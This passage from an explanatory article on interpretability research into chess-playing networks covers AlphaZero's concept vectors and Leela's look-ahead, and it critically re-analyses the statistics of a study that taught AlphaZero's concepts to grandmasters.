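The comparison is rough because the early human figure comes from only 135 recorded games, mostly between fairly skilled players, while AlphaZero's record includes its weak play from early in training. AlphaZero's training games also included randomness to encourage exploration, which helps explain why its policy still gives some probability to many first moves.

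The researchers also trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting weights and compared the networks' play in the Ruy Lopez opening. Black has two main replies, moving a pawn to a6 or a knight to f6. The knight move is the Berlin Defence, which players long thought slightly inferior until Kramnik championed it, and many experts now consider the two replies equally good. Two of the trained networks gave the Berlin a probability of about 90% and the pawn move less than 5%. The other two gave the pawn move a much higher probability than the Berlin.

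Someone who studied only one of these networks could easily have concluded that one reply was much better. A strong preference in the policy may be an accident of training, so it is worth checking whether a second training run produces it too before drawing a lesson from it.

### Looking without a list of concepts

A probe can find only concepts that somebody has already defined. To look for others, McGrath and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation, which breaks activations down into a small number of recurring patterns. Each layer of AlphaZero has 256 activations for each of the 64 squares. The method approximates the list **a**ₛ for square *s* as a weighted sum of patterns **f**ₖ:

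**a**ₛ ≈ Σₖ *ω*ₛₖ**f**ₖ

None of the weights or patterns can be negative, so patterns add together without cancelling out. The researchers fitted 36 patterns in each layer, 720 in all. They then coloured the squares of a chessboard according to each pattern's weights and tried to work out what the pattern represented.

Some patterns were easy to recognise. One pattern in the first layer marked the squares a piece could reach diagonally, but only up to three squares away. Longer diagonals appeared in later layers because each layer combines information only from nearby squares. Another pattern, in the third layer, counted how many enemy pieces could move to each square.

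Most patterns in the later layers remained unexplained. The probes' scores had also mostly stopped rising by the tenth layer, so the second half of the network was doing something outside the list of human concepts. Those layers might contain new chess ideas, but a pattern can also be hard to interpret because the researchers chose the wrong number of patterns to look for, or because it makes sense only in combination with others.

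### Readable but perhaps unused

A probe can predict king safety from a layer even if the network doesn't use king safety to choose its moves. The network may instead represent something that usually accompanies king safety in the positions the researchers chose. Testing the probe on new positions from the same collection doesn't rule this out, because the two will occur together there as well.

One of McGrath and colleagues' analyses shows how the choice of positions can mislead. They measured which pieces tended to be on the board when a given activation in the first layer was high. One activation responded to a formation in the centre, but rooks also tended to be in two far corners, too far away to affect it. This is because the formation occurs mostly in openings, when the rooks have not yet moved.

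A better way to test whether a network uses some information is to change its activations and see whether its move changes. Outside researchers couldn't access AlphaZero's network, but they could run this test on Leela Chess Zero.

### Changing Leela's activations

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether Leela's network looks ahead when it runs without search. They chose puzzles that Leela solved but a weaker network did not. In one, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4.

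Their main method, activation patching, has three steps:

1. Run the network on the puzzle, and then on a slightly altered version in which the solution no longer works.
2. Run the original puzzle again, but replace the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered version.
3. Measure how much less probability the network gives to the correct move.

If the probability of the correct first move falls sharply, the network was using information stored at that square. In the tenth layer, replacing the activations at the square where White's second move would land (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the correct first move, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential other square, excluding the first move's destination and the square the researchers had altered, reduced the log odds by an average of only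 0.55.

Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the player's second move from Leela's activations. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a random network. Together with the patching results, this is good evidence that Leela represents a future move and uses it to choose its current one, at least in difficult puzzles that it solves.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found weaker signs of look-ahead as far as the player's fourth move, and evidence that Leela considers alternative lines. The effects varied greatly with the type of position, and Cruz could not say whether they reflected true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

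A network may find the right move and still not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) converted the activations at each layer of Leela into a choice of move. In many puzzles, an earlier layer chose the solution, often a sacrifice, and the final layer replaced it with a quieter move. The patching experiments still showed look-ahead in these puzzles. When the researchers altered the activations to make Leela give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

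A network's internals may contain a better answer than its output. But Sandmann and colleagues knew which answer was better because the puzzles came with solutions. In general the earlier layers play much worse, and in one tournament the second-to-last layer was about 600 Elo points weaker than the full network. Someone studying an unfamiliar position would therefore have little reason to trust an earlier layer's move over the final one.

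In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke down a newer Leela network into features, which are patterns that are each active in only a few situations. They did not need to name a feature before finding it, and they checked their interpretations against the rules of chess. One feature marks squares that an enemy rook defends along a row.

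The researchers tested the rook feature in a position where White can checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. Leela gave the move a probability of only 28.8%. When they activated the feature on h7, as if a rook defended the pawn, the probability fell to 9.3%. Switching off a different feature, which detects White's own pawn on g2, raised the probability to 90.6%. That pawn has nothing to do with the checkmate, so the second result shows a quirk in Leela similar to the one behind KataGo's trouble with rings.

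### Whether anyone learned new chess

None of these studies of AlphaZero and Leela tested whether people played better after seeing the results. Lin and colleagues came closest by asking three chess players to rate how consistent the features were. The players gave one type of feature an average of 4.15 out of 5, compared with 2.05 for the network's individual neurons. This shows that the features are easier to interpret, but not that they contain anything the players didn't know.

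Researchers mostly identified ideas that players already had, such as material, king safety, defended squares and looking ahead. Probes could find only these kinds of ideas because the researchers supplied the concepts to test for. But AlphaZero had learned without human games, so finding so many familiar concepts in it made it more plausible that people could understand the rest of what it had learned. McGrath and colleagues ended by asking whether people could go beyond human knowledge and learn something new, which would require a way to search AlphaZero's activations for concepts that nobody had named.

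## How new concepts were extracted from AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's plans to find concepts that nobody had named. There is usually a reason when AlphaZero's search prefers one line of play to another, and they assumed it would appear as a difference between the network's activations along the two lines. They turned these differences into concept vectors, which are directions in the space of activations. They then discarded the vectors that did not help teach a weaker network and those that already seemed to be present in human games.

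By working with whole lines of play, the researchers could also include AlphaZero's search. Earlier studies of concepts in AlphaZero had looked at how its network responds to single positions. But a plan like the one behind Qc1 unfolds over many moves, and AlphaZero chooses it using both the network and the search.

### Positions that AlphaZero learned late

Most positions in AlphaZero's games require only moves that any grandmaster would find. To find more difficult ideas, the researchers took two versions of AlphaZero that were 75 Elo points apart and searched its games for positions where the two policies preferred different moves. By the Elo formula, the stronger version would score about 61% against the weaker one. Both versions were already very strong, so the differences between them probably come from what AlphaZero learned late in training.

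People may already know an idea that AlphaZero learned late, because a program may learn things in a different order than people do. The two versions might also disagree about moves that are equally good, as separately trained copies of AlphaZero seem to have done in the Ruy Lopez opening. The researchers removed some of these cases at the next step by ignoring pairs of lines that the search rated about equally.

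### From a plan to a vector

AlphaZero chooses a line by taking the best-rated move at every turn in its search tree. The researchers compared this line with a worse one from the same tree, which the search had rated lower or visited less often. They ran the positions from both lines through the network and recorded the activations in one layer. Let **z**⁺ₜ be the activations *t* moves into the chosen line, and **z**⁻ₜ the activations at the same point in the worse line.

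They then looked for the vector **v** with the smallest total Σ|*vᵢ*| such that

**v** · **z**⁺ₜ ≥ **v** · **z**⁻ₜ for every step *t*.

The product **v** · **z** measures how strongly the concept is present in a position. The concept must therefore be at least as strong at each step of the chosen line as at the same step of the worse one. As with the probes, minimising the total pushes most entries of **v** to zero. Here, this is meant to make each concept a single unit of knowledge.

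As printed, the problem has a useless solution in which every entry of **v** is zero. Both sides of every inequality are then zero, and the total is as small as it can be. In the preprint's appendix, Schut and colleagues name the software they used, CVXPY, but give no margin or scaling that would exclude this solution. They obtained non-zero vectors, so they must have excluded it somehow. The usual way is to require the left side to exceed the right by a fixed margin, such as 1.

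A small example shows what the method does with a margin of 1. Suppose the layer has only two activations and each line has two steps. The difference **z**⁺ − **z**⁻ is (1, 2) at the first step and (1, −1) at the second. If **v** = (*a*, *b*), the requirements are:

*a* + 2*b* ≥ 1

*a* − *b* ≥ 1

The solution with the smallest total is **v** = (1, 0), because a positive *b* would force *a* above 1 under the second requirement, and a negative *b* would do so under the first. The method therefore gives weight to the activation that is higher in the chosen line at both steps, and none to the one that is higher at one step and lower at the other. The size of the margin doesn't affect the direction of **v**. A margin of 2, for example, would give (2, 0).

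AlphaZero may also choose a line to avoid something, such as losing a piece. For these plans the researchers reversed the inequality. This only changes the sign of **v**, so one cannot tell from the inequalities whether a plan seeks active pieces or avoids passive ones.

### Too many possible vectors

Many unrelated vectors would fit a single pair of lines, because a line of ten moves gives only ten inequalities, while layer 19 of the network has 16,384 activations. The researchers therefore added more lines that were worse than the chosen one, some of which branch off from it after one or more moves. They stopped adding branches five moves before the end so that enough of each line was always left to compare.

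This helps, but comparing a ten-move line with six alternatives still gives at most 60 inequalities. A problem of this type always has a best solution with no more non-zero entries than inequalities, so **v** may depend on only a few dozen activations. Some of those might differ between the lines for incidental reasons, such as which square a piece stands on.

A similar study of Leela Chess Zero, *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024), ran into problems of this kind. It compared chosen and worse lines using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Some features looked like chess ideas, such as a threat by a rook, but one responded mostly to a single corner square, and another responded to one particular line of play, as if the autoencoder had memorised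 it.

Poupart also trained a linear probe on these features to tell chosen lines from worse ones across many positions. Its best F1 score was 0.578, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5. This doesn't directly test Schut and colleagues' method, which looks for a separate direction for each plan, and Poupart generated the lines from Leela's network without a full search. Still, the result suggests that no simple pattern identifies good plans in every position.

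A plan can also involve several concepts, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that they looked for only one. If the differences in the small example were (1, 0) at the first step and (0, 1) at the second, the answer would be **v** = (1, 1), which combines two activations that may be unrelated.

### Tests on familiar concepts

Before using the method to find unknown concepts, the researchers tested it on known ones. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, an analysis on Lichess, lists the types they used: the presence of particular pieces, concepts from Stockfish's formula, openings, and themes from the Strategic Test Suite, a set of 1,500 expert-labelled positions. For a labelled concept, positions that have it should score higher on **v** than positions that lack it. Schut and colleagues report that the method found high-quality vectors for these concepts and needed relatively little data.

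The researchers also used amplification, which strengthens a concept in the network's activations to see how its choice of move changes. If the network then favours moves that fit the concept, the concept's vector has some influence on play.

Tests on familiar concepts are only indirect evidence about the new ones. People already know many positions that share a labelled concept, and each one narrows down **v**, whereas the search for a new concept starts from a single plan, and nobody knows in advance whether other positions share the concept.

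In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) tested how well such vectors work in unusual positions. They adapted the method to another chess network and six labelled concepts, such as control of the centre. (The formula they print is also smallest when **v** is zero.) Using the vectors, they identified the concepts with 77% to 86% accuracy in ordinary chess. Accuracy was 4 to 11 percentage points lower in Chess960, a variant in which the back-row pieces start in a shuffled order. The network plays Chess960 much worse than ordinary chess, so the drop may come from what the network had learned rather than from the vectors.

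This work assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction. That has held for many concepts in many networks, but some could be represented differently. If the network represented a concept by having either of two activations high but not both, no single direction would capture it. Schut and colleagues accept that they may have missed such concepts, but this does not cast doubt on the ones they found.

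### Qc1 as a prototype

A chess player cannot use a vector of 16,384 numbers, so the researchers looked for prototypes, which are positions where the vector fits AlphaZero's plan. For each position in a large collection, they ran the search, took the chosen line and a worse one, and checked whether **v** · **z**⁺ₜ ≥ **v** · **z**⁻ₜ held at every step.

The position where AlphaZero plays Qc1 is a prototype of one such concept. Suppose the worse line starts with Rxh5, the capture that most players would choose. After one move, the two boards differ only in that the queen has gone back to c1 in one and a rook has captured on h5 in the other. The vector must already score the board with the queen on c1 at least as high as the other.

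The positions then diverge further, as White regroups in one line and keeps attacking on the kingside in the other. The inequality has to hold at every move. If it does, something in the network's response to the regrouping matches the direction **v** from the first quiet move, well before the pieces reach their new squares.

The only reason to think Qc1 is an example of a concept is that the same vector also has to fit other positions. The method supplied only the vector and the positions. Schut and colleagues added their rough label, about manoeuvres that span the board, afterwards.

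Some positions will pass the test by luck, so in a large enough collection even a meaningless vector would have some prototypes. If **v** had nothing to do with a position, each inequality would still hold about half the time, and ten independent inequalities would all hold in about one position in a thousand. But successive positions in a line are very similar, so the inequalities tend to hold or fail together, which makes chance matches more common.

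Passing the test also doesn't show that **v** is the reason AlphaZero plays Qc1. One could check this by removing **v** from the activations and seeing whether the network still ranks Qc1 first.

### Teaching a weaker network

If a set of prototypes was grouped only by chance, studying some of them should not help much with the rest. The researchers used this to filter the concepts before involving any grandmasters. The student was an earlier copy of AlphaZero, saved during training, which could play chess but presumably did not know the concept. They chose the latest copy whose top move matched the final network's in fewer than 20% of the test positions.

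They divided each concept's prototypes at random into a training set and a test set. The student then learned to imitate the teacher, the final network, by adjusting its weights to reduce

Σ KL(*π*ₜₑₐ꜀ₕₑᵣ(*x*), *π*ₛₜᵤ𝒹ₑₙₜ(*x*)).

The sum is over the training positions *x*, and *π* is the probability a network's policy gives each move. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. Afterwards, the researchers counted how often the student and teacher ranked the same move highest in the test positions, which the student had not been trained on.

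Because a weak network usually improves by copying a strong one on any positions, the researchers also trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games as a control. In the preprint's appendix, Schut and colleagues describe constructing the control with a random concept vector. The student learned unseen prototypes faster from other prototypes of the same concept than from the random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, it reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play training.

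The student trained on prototypes also did better on random positions than the student trained on random positions. Part of the benefit was therefore general, perhaps because prototypes are more instructive than the average position regardless of the concept. Showing that a set of prototypes teaches a particular concept would require a larger advantage on that concept's test positions than on other positions. A stricter test would use prototypes of a different concept as the control.

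This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts, which Schut and colleagues attribute to the rule for choosing the student. A concept may have been removed because no suitable earlier copy of the network disagreed with the final one often enough, not because a student tried to learn it and failed.

The student also had advantages a person lacks. It shared AlphaZero's architecture and much of its training, received the teacher's probability for every move, and went through the examples dozens of times. A concept it could learn might still be too complicated for a grandmaster who sees only a few positions. The filter is therefore more useful for discarding vectors with no consistent content than for predicting what people can learn.

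The test also doesn't check whether the concept is good chess, because it always counts the teacher's move as correct. If AlphaZero had a blind spot like KataGo's for rings of stones, a student could learn the same mistake from the prototypes, and the concept would still pass.

### Evidence that AlphaZero's games contain something extra

The remaining concepts were teachable but could still have been familiar to any strong player. To find where in the network new ideas were likely to be, the researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network and compared the ranks of the two sets of activations in several layers. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the activations vary. If one activation is always twice another, for example, the two add only one to the rank.

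| | Grandmasters' games | AlphaZero's games | Maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Layer 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| Layer 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

In layer 19, the last layer of the network's main part, AlphaZero's games span 412 more directions than the grandmasters' games. In layer 23, which belongs to the policy, they span 227 more. Schut and colleagues treat the number of directions, called the rank, as a rough measure of the number of concepts, and they searched for new concepts in these two layers.

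The extra directions might only mean that AlphaZero's games contain more varied positions. Schut and colleagues argue against this because the input to the network has a slightly lower rank for AlphaZero's games than for human ones. But input rank may be a poor measure of variety. Both input ranks are close to 736, the number of ways to put one of the twelve kinds of chess piece on a square where it can legally stand. Any large collection of games might come close to that number, however varied its combinations of pieces were. Later layers respond to combinations, so more unusual combinations in AlphaZero's games could raise the rank in those layers without any new concept.

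The differences are also modest, at about 5% in layer 19 and 3% in layer 23. They are a reasonable guide to where to look for new concepts, but weak evidence that AlphaZero has learned something people don't know.

### The novelty filter

The researchers then gave each concept a novelty score. For each set of games, they found the main directions in which the activations vary and put them in order of importance. They took the first *k* directions from the human games and found the combination that came closest to **v**. They did the same with AlphaZero's games and calculated

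novelty = (error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games).

The vector **v** in the earlier example is (1, 0). With *k* = 1, if the main direction in the human games is (0.6, 0.8), its closest multiple to **v** is (0.36, 0.48), at a distance of 0.8. If the main direction in AlphaZero's games is (0.8, 0.6), its closest multiple is (0.64, 0.48), at a distance of 0.6. The novelty score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the direction from AlphaZero's games fits the concept better. The researchers kept a concept only if its novelty score was positive for every value of *k* they tried.

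This filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teaching test. Of every 10,000 candidates, about 240 would pass that test and about 175 would pass both filters.

Most concepts were likely to pass the filter because the researchers had extracted them from positions in AlphaZero's games, and a vector tends to fit the kind of data it came from. The scores would be easier to interpret alongside scores for familiar concepts, such as space or king safety, extracted from AlphaZero's games in the same way. If the familiar concepts passed about as often, the filter would be detecting positions typical of AlphaZero's games rather than new ideas.

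People also understand ideas that rarely appear in their games. A grandmaster may understand a queen sacrifice but seldom get the chance to play it, or may avoid it because it is too hard to calculate over the board. The idea would then be rare in human games and look new. Conversely, an idea could look familiar although no person had ever noticed it, because the activations record how AlphaZero's network responds to a human position, including anything in it that the players overlooked.

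Schut and colleagues scored novelty numerically because they thought judging it by eye was too subjective. But the score cannot replace the search of earlier work that King recommends. For chess, that would mean looking through books and annotated games for the same plan, and asking experts who had not seen AlphaZero's answer.

### Connecting new concepts to named ones

The method represents each new concept as a vector, without a written description. To get some idea of what the vectors meant, the researchers built a graph connecting the new concepts to labelled ones from Stockfish and the Strategic Test Suite. Each connection's weight depends on how strongly the two concepts are related and how often they occur together. The connections have a direction, so the link from A to B can differ from the link from B to A.

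They published part of the graph for a concept with two prototypes that look very different. In one, White plays a bishop to g5 on move 9 to provoke Black into moving a pawn to h6, then retreats the bishop to e3. This prepares the sacrifice from the Lichess comparison, in which White gives up the queen for a knight and bishop. The sacrifice works only with the pawn on h6. In the other prototype, White plays the quiet move Qd2 on move 21. One continuation leads to a pawn sacrifice on b4 five moves later, which opens lines near White's own king.

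In the graph, this concept has a positive connection to White's space (roughly, how much territory White controls), and space has a negative connection back to the concept. Schut and colleagues interpret this as a plan to gain space, which is easier when White has little to begin with. The concept and recapturing also have positive connections in both directions, perhaps because White often wins material back later in the plan.

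These connections are plausible, but they leave out most of what a player would want to know. Many ordinary moves gain space, and the graph doesn't show when to provoke a pawn or prepare a sacrifice. It can also link an idea only to concepts that somebody has labelled, so an idea not closely related to any of them would have few informative links.

A reader who commented on *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* could not see what the two positions had in common, and Schut and colleagues concede that it may not be immediately clear. They suggest that the concept involves using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for longer-term goals, often to improve the placement of White's pieces, but that description would fit many good chess moves. The two positions may share something precise that has no name yet, or they may share only a few activations, in which case there is no single idea to describe.

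*AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that newer models can justify their actions in English, which makes it easier to learn from them. But a fluent explanation may not match the computation that produced the move, whereas a concept vector at least comes from AlphaZero's own activations. Schut and colleagues taught the grandmasters using the prototypes, without verbal explanations.

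## Did the grandmasters learn the new concepts?

A neural network could learn the concepts that survived both filters from examples, and Schut and colleagues next tried them on people. They recruited four grandmasters who have all held world championship titles. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik had already examined AlphaZero's games for the earlier work with probes, so at least one of the four knew its style well.

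The researchers wanted players this strong because they expected new ideas to lie just beyond what experts already know. If a club player had failed to learn from AlphaZero's plans, nobody could have told whether the plans were too hard for everyone or only for club players.

### Three rounds of puzzles

In phase 1, each grandmaster received four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, chose a move in every puzzle and summarised their reasoning. In phase 2, they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's main line and a few side variations. In phase 3, they solved new puzzles from the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

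The researchers randomly divided each concept's puzzles between phases 1 and 3. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved in phase 1 | Solved in phase 3 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | +9 |
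| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +22 |

The paper reports a 6% gain for grandmaster 4, or one more puzzle solved out of 16. But this player had only 15 puzzles in phase 3, so the success rate rose by 9 points.

All four grandmasters improved, and their overall score rose from a quarter of the puzzles to just under half. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues conclude that people could learn most of the concepts. But they gave each grandmaster a different set, so the result for any one concept comes from one person and about eight positions.

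### Reworking the statistics

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero, which would be very strong evidence for such a small study. The calculations below, which are not in the paper, use only its published counts and give a much weaker result.

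The total rose from 13 to 24 correct answers, so the changes for the 13 concepts must add up to 11. Each change is a whole number of puzzles. The least spread-out set of changes with eight rises, three ties and two falls is

2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, −1, −1.

These have a standard deviation of 1.14, which gives a standard error of 1.14/√13 ≈ 0.32. The average gain is 0.85/0.32 ≈ 2.7 standard errors, and a *t*-test gives *p* ≈ 0.02. Any other set of changes that fits the counts is more spread out, so this is the most favourable case. The published figure of 0.12 may measure something other than the variation between concepts.

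A sign test counts only the direction of each change, not its size. If study made no difference, each of the ten concept scores that changed would be equally likely to rise or fall, and a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would happen about 11% of the time.

Comparing all 52 answers from phase 1 with all 51 from phase 3, regardless of concept, gives a rise of 22 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 40. Even this interval is too narrow, because it treats every answer as independent, and answers from the same player on the same concept probably are not.

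Nearly half the improvement came from grandmaster 1, who solved nothing in phase 1. The other three went from 13 out of 40 to 19 out of 39, a rise of 16 percentage points that could easily be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.14).

The grandmasters probably matched AlphaZero more often after studying its lines, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain. The results for single concepts are hardly worth interpreting, because a player with a constant 25% chance of solving each puzzle would still improve by two or more puzzles on a concept about one time in ten by luck alone. Schut and colleagues agree that the sample is small and describe the study as a proof of concept.

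### Bishop to g5

One of the phase 1 puzzles was the position where AlphaZero plays its bishop to g5 on move 9 to provoke a pawn move. The grandmaster put the bishop on e3 straight away, a natural developing move. One of AlphaZero's lines continues like this:

| Move | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Bishop to g5 | Pawn to h6, attacking the bishop |
| 10 | Bishop back to e3 | Castles |
| 11 | Knight takes knight on d4 | Pawn takes knight |
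| 12 | Queen takes pawn on d4 | Knight to g4, uncovering an attack on the queen |
| 13 | Pawn takes knight on g4 | Bishop takes queen |
| 14 | Bishop takes bishop | |

After move 10, White's bishop is on e3 and it is Black's turn, just as after the grandmaster's move, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7. AlphaZero has in effect given Black a free pawn move, because it evaluates Black's position as worse with the pawn on h6.

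The pawn matters on move 13, when White lets Black take the queen. By the usual count, White gives up nine points and gets back seven by taking a knight, a bishop and the pawn from move 12. White's remaining bishop is then on the long diagonal leading to the squares beside Black's king, and Black has lost the bishop that guarded them. According to Schut and colleagues, the pawn on h6 leaves the king vulnerable enough to give White the better position.

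White also has a less spectacular reason to play the bishop to g5. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* points out that if White plays the bishop straight to e3, Black can exchange knights on f3, move the other knight to h5 and push a pawn to f5, with a good position. That push is weaker once Black's pawn is on h6. A grandmaster could find AlphaZero's move for this reason without seeing the queen sacrifice, and the scoring would not distinguish between the two reasons.

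A similar problem arises in the puzzle from the same concept where a quiet queen move to d2 prepares a pawn sacrifice on b4. After studying the line, the grandmaster gave sensible reasons for the queen move: it stops a black knight from reaching e4, protects f4 and prepares for b4. But he or she called the b4 advance itself "not natural". A player could get the queen move right for the ordinary reasons without considering the sacrifice.

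### When the lesson failed

The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles in phase 1 and two of the four in phase 3. Schut and colleagues present this as evidence that people can learn the concept, but the grandmaster still missed half of the new positions after studying four others closely. Four examples may have been too few, or the positions may have less in common for a person than for AlphaZero.

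The two concepts on which scores fell are harder to examine because the researchers withheld individual answers for privacy. Neither can belong to grandmaster 1, whose starting scores were already the lowest possible. Schut and colleagues suggest that differences in puzzle difficulty, concepts that were hard to teach, and overthinking may all have affected the results. Overthinking is a natural risk in this design because a player who has just seen a dozen strange moves turn out to be right may start to distrust ordinary ones, including some that AlphaZero would play.

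Studying a solution can also teach a player about only one position. For instance, seeing why Black's attack fails after AlphaZero's queen move to a1 gives little help with judging attacks in other positions.

### Learning what kind of answer to expect

The test of the grandmasters had no control. The student network's test did include one, a copy of the network trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and even that copy improved somewhat. A grandmaster might also gain something from seeing AlphaZero's lines in any dozen positions, whatever concepts those positions contained.

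The grandmasters may have learned what sort of move the researchers were looking for. Suppose a player narrows every puzzle down to a natural move and a strange one, and AlphaZero's choice is always the strange one. The player picks the strange move a quarter of the time in phase 1 and, after seeing AlphaZero's answers, half the time in phase 3. The score rises from 25% to 50%, almost exactly the pooled result, though the player has learned nothing about when the strange move works.

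Schut and colleagues accept that such priming may explain part of the improvement, but they argue that top players routinely look for non-obvious ideas when they analyse, so a hint to do so should affect them less than it would affect weaker players. This argument has some merit, but the phase 1 scores weaken it. Even if the grandmasters were already looking for such ideas, they found AlphaZero's move only a quarter of the time, so a hint could still have raised their scores considerably.

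Priming would be easier to rule out if some puzzles had been traps, in which the strange move looks tempting but the natural one is correct. Players who had only become more adventurous would do worse on these, while players who understood the concept would not.

### Concepts or calculation

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* attributes the grandmasters' missed moves to weaker calculation rather than missing concepts. It adds that weighing several ideas against each other can be harder than finding them.

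The bishop move to g5 partly supports this. Provoking a pawn weakness is a standard idea, as Schut and colleagues say. To find the queen sacrifice from the starting position, a player has to look eleven half-moves ahead and then judge a position with very unusual material. White must also have an answer to each of Black's alternatives along the way.

Grandmasters do not become better at calculating by looking at a dozen solutions. If solving the puzzles depended only on calculation, their scores on new puzzles should have stayed about the same. Any real improvement must come from something they could learn quickly, such as a sense of which moves are worth calculating. That might be a new concept, or just the general hint to take strange moves seriously. The improvement is therefore stronger evidence against the calculation explanation than it is evidence that the grandmasters learned the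 concepts.

The grandmasters' comments don't show whether they learned the new concepts. They called the ideas "clever" and "something new", and one solution "hard to spot". But they had already seen AlphaZero's answers, and a move can be new and hard to spot because of its tactics alone.

### AlphaZero's move as the correct answer

The grandmasters were scored on whether they matched AlphaZero's move, which is not quite the same as playing well. AlphaZero is far stronger than any person, so its move is usually good, even if it has blind spots like KataGo's. The more common problem is probably that another move is nearly as good. A grandmaster who chooses that move gets no credit, and one who switches from it to AlphaZero's move in phase 3 appears to have learned something.

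*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) uses the Lichess formula, under which an advantage of 0.75 pawns corresponds to about a 57% chance of winning and 1.25 pawns to about 61%. If AlphaZero's move kept the larger advantage and the player's move kept the smaller one, the player would lose only four percentage points but score zero. The researchers who tested the grandmasters could have used a graded score, like the one for professional Go players, based on how much each answer gave away.

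Schut and colleagues published all the puzzles from the study, so anyone can look for such cases by using a current engine to compare AlphaZero's move with the alternatives. The Lichess analysis examines the line with the queen sacrifice, but nobody seems to have published a check of the whole set. Such a check could show which puzzles have more than one good solution, but without the grandmasters' individual answers it could not show how many points they unfairly lost.

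### Work since the study

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with other grandmasters. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning* (2026), a review of recent chess research, finds that research on explanation and human–AI complementarity is less developed than research on evaluating positions and choosing moves. It also warns that better human performance alone does not show synergy between people and machines.

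Press and Golubev come closest to a follow-up, but they test explanations rather than learners. They take a good move and a weaker one and use Stockfish 18 to generate positions that could follow from each. They give a language model four positions of each kind and ask it to write a short program that returns "true" for positions after the good move and "false" for the others. The program has to express a chess idea, such as a safer king or a dangerous passed pawn. They then run it on 24 positions that the model was not given.

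Eight of these are near misses. They begin with the same good move, but the player later makes a mistake and loses the advantage, so they closely resemble the good positions. In one example, the explanation was that Black has a pawn on d6. This was true of the positions given to the model, but also of a near miss, so it did not explain why White or Black stood better.

The researchers measured each explanation's accuracy on good positions, bad positions and near misses, and used the lowest of the three as its score. When they simply asked the language model Fable 5 for explanations, the average score was 3.1%. They then had it build a library of general ideas, keeping those that occurred more often in the winning positions than in the losing ones in a set of 200,000. Explanations from the library averaged 29.6%. This is a large improvement, but most explanations were still unreliable on at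 least one kind of position.

Fifteen titled players, all below grandmaster level, compared pairs of explanations and preferred the one from the library in 59.9% of 232 choices. The 95% interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, which includes an even split. When two players judged the same pair, they agreed only 63% of the time. Press and Golubev did not test whether the players chose better moves after reading the explanations.

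They do cite a study that is closer to teaching, *Communicating chess strategies in natural language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026). It turns engine lines into written plans and tests whether people and language models can follow them when the opponent departs from the engine line. This is worth testing because a grandmaster who has learned only AlphaZero's main line is stuck as soon as the opponent leaves it. But written plans and sets of unlabelled positions are different kinds of lesson, so success with one would not show that the other works.

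### A fairer experiment

A convincing repeat of the grandmaster study would need puzzles whose answers do not depend on AlphaZero's evaluations. Researchers could have several current engines analyse each position and keep only the positions with one clearly best move. The engines would need a long time for each position, because the benefits of AlphaZero's plans may appear only after many moves. Feng, Veeriah and colleagues, in *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, similarly used engine search statistics to reward a puzzle generator for unique solutions.

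The puzzles should include near misses, positions that look right for an idea but aren't. For the queen sacrifice, a good pair would be the position after Black's twelfth move with the pawn on h6 and the same position with the pawn on h7. A player who understands the idea should give up the queen in the first and keep it in the second. Players should see the two positions well apart, mixed in with other puzzles, so that the pawn's different square doesn't give the answer away.

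A control group would take care of priming. Suppose there are twelve concepts. Half the players study AlphaZero's lines for concepts 1 to 6 and the other half study concepts 7 to 12. Everyone then solves new puzzles from all twelve. Both groups have had the same practice and the same encouragement to look for strange moves, so the effect of teaching is

(score on concepts the player studied) − (score on concepts the player did not study).

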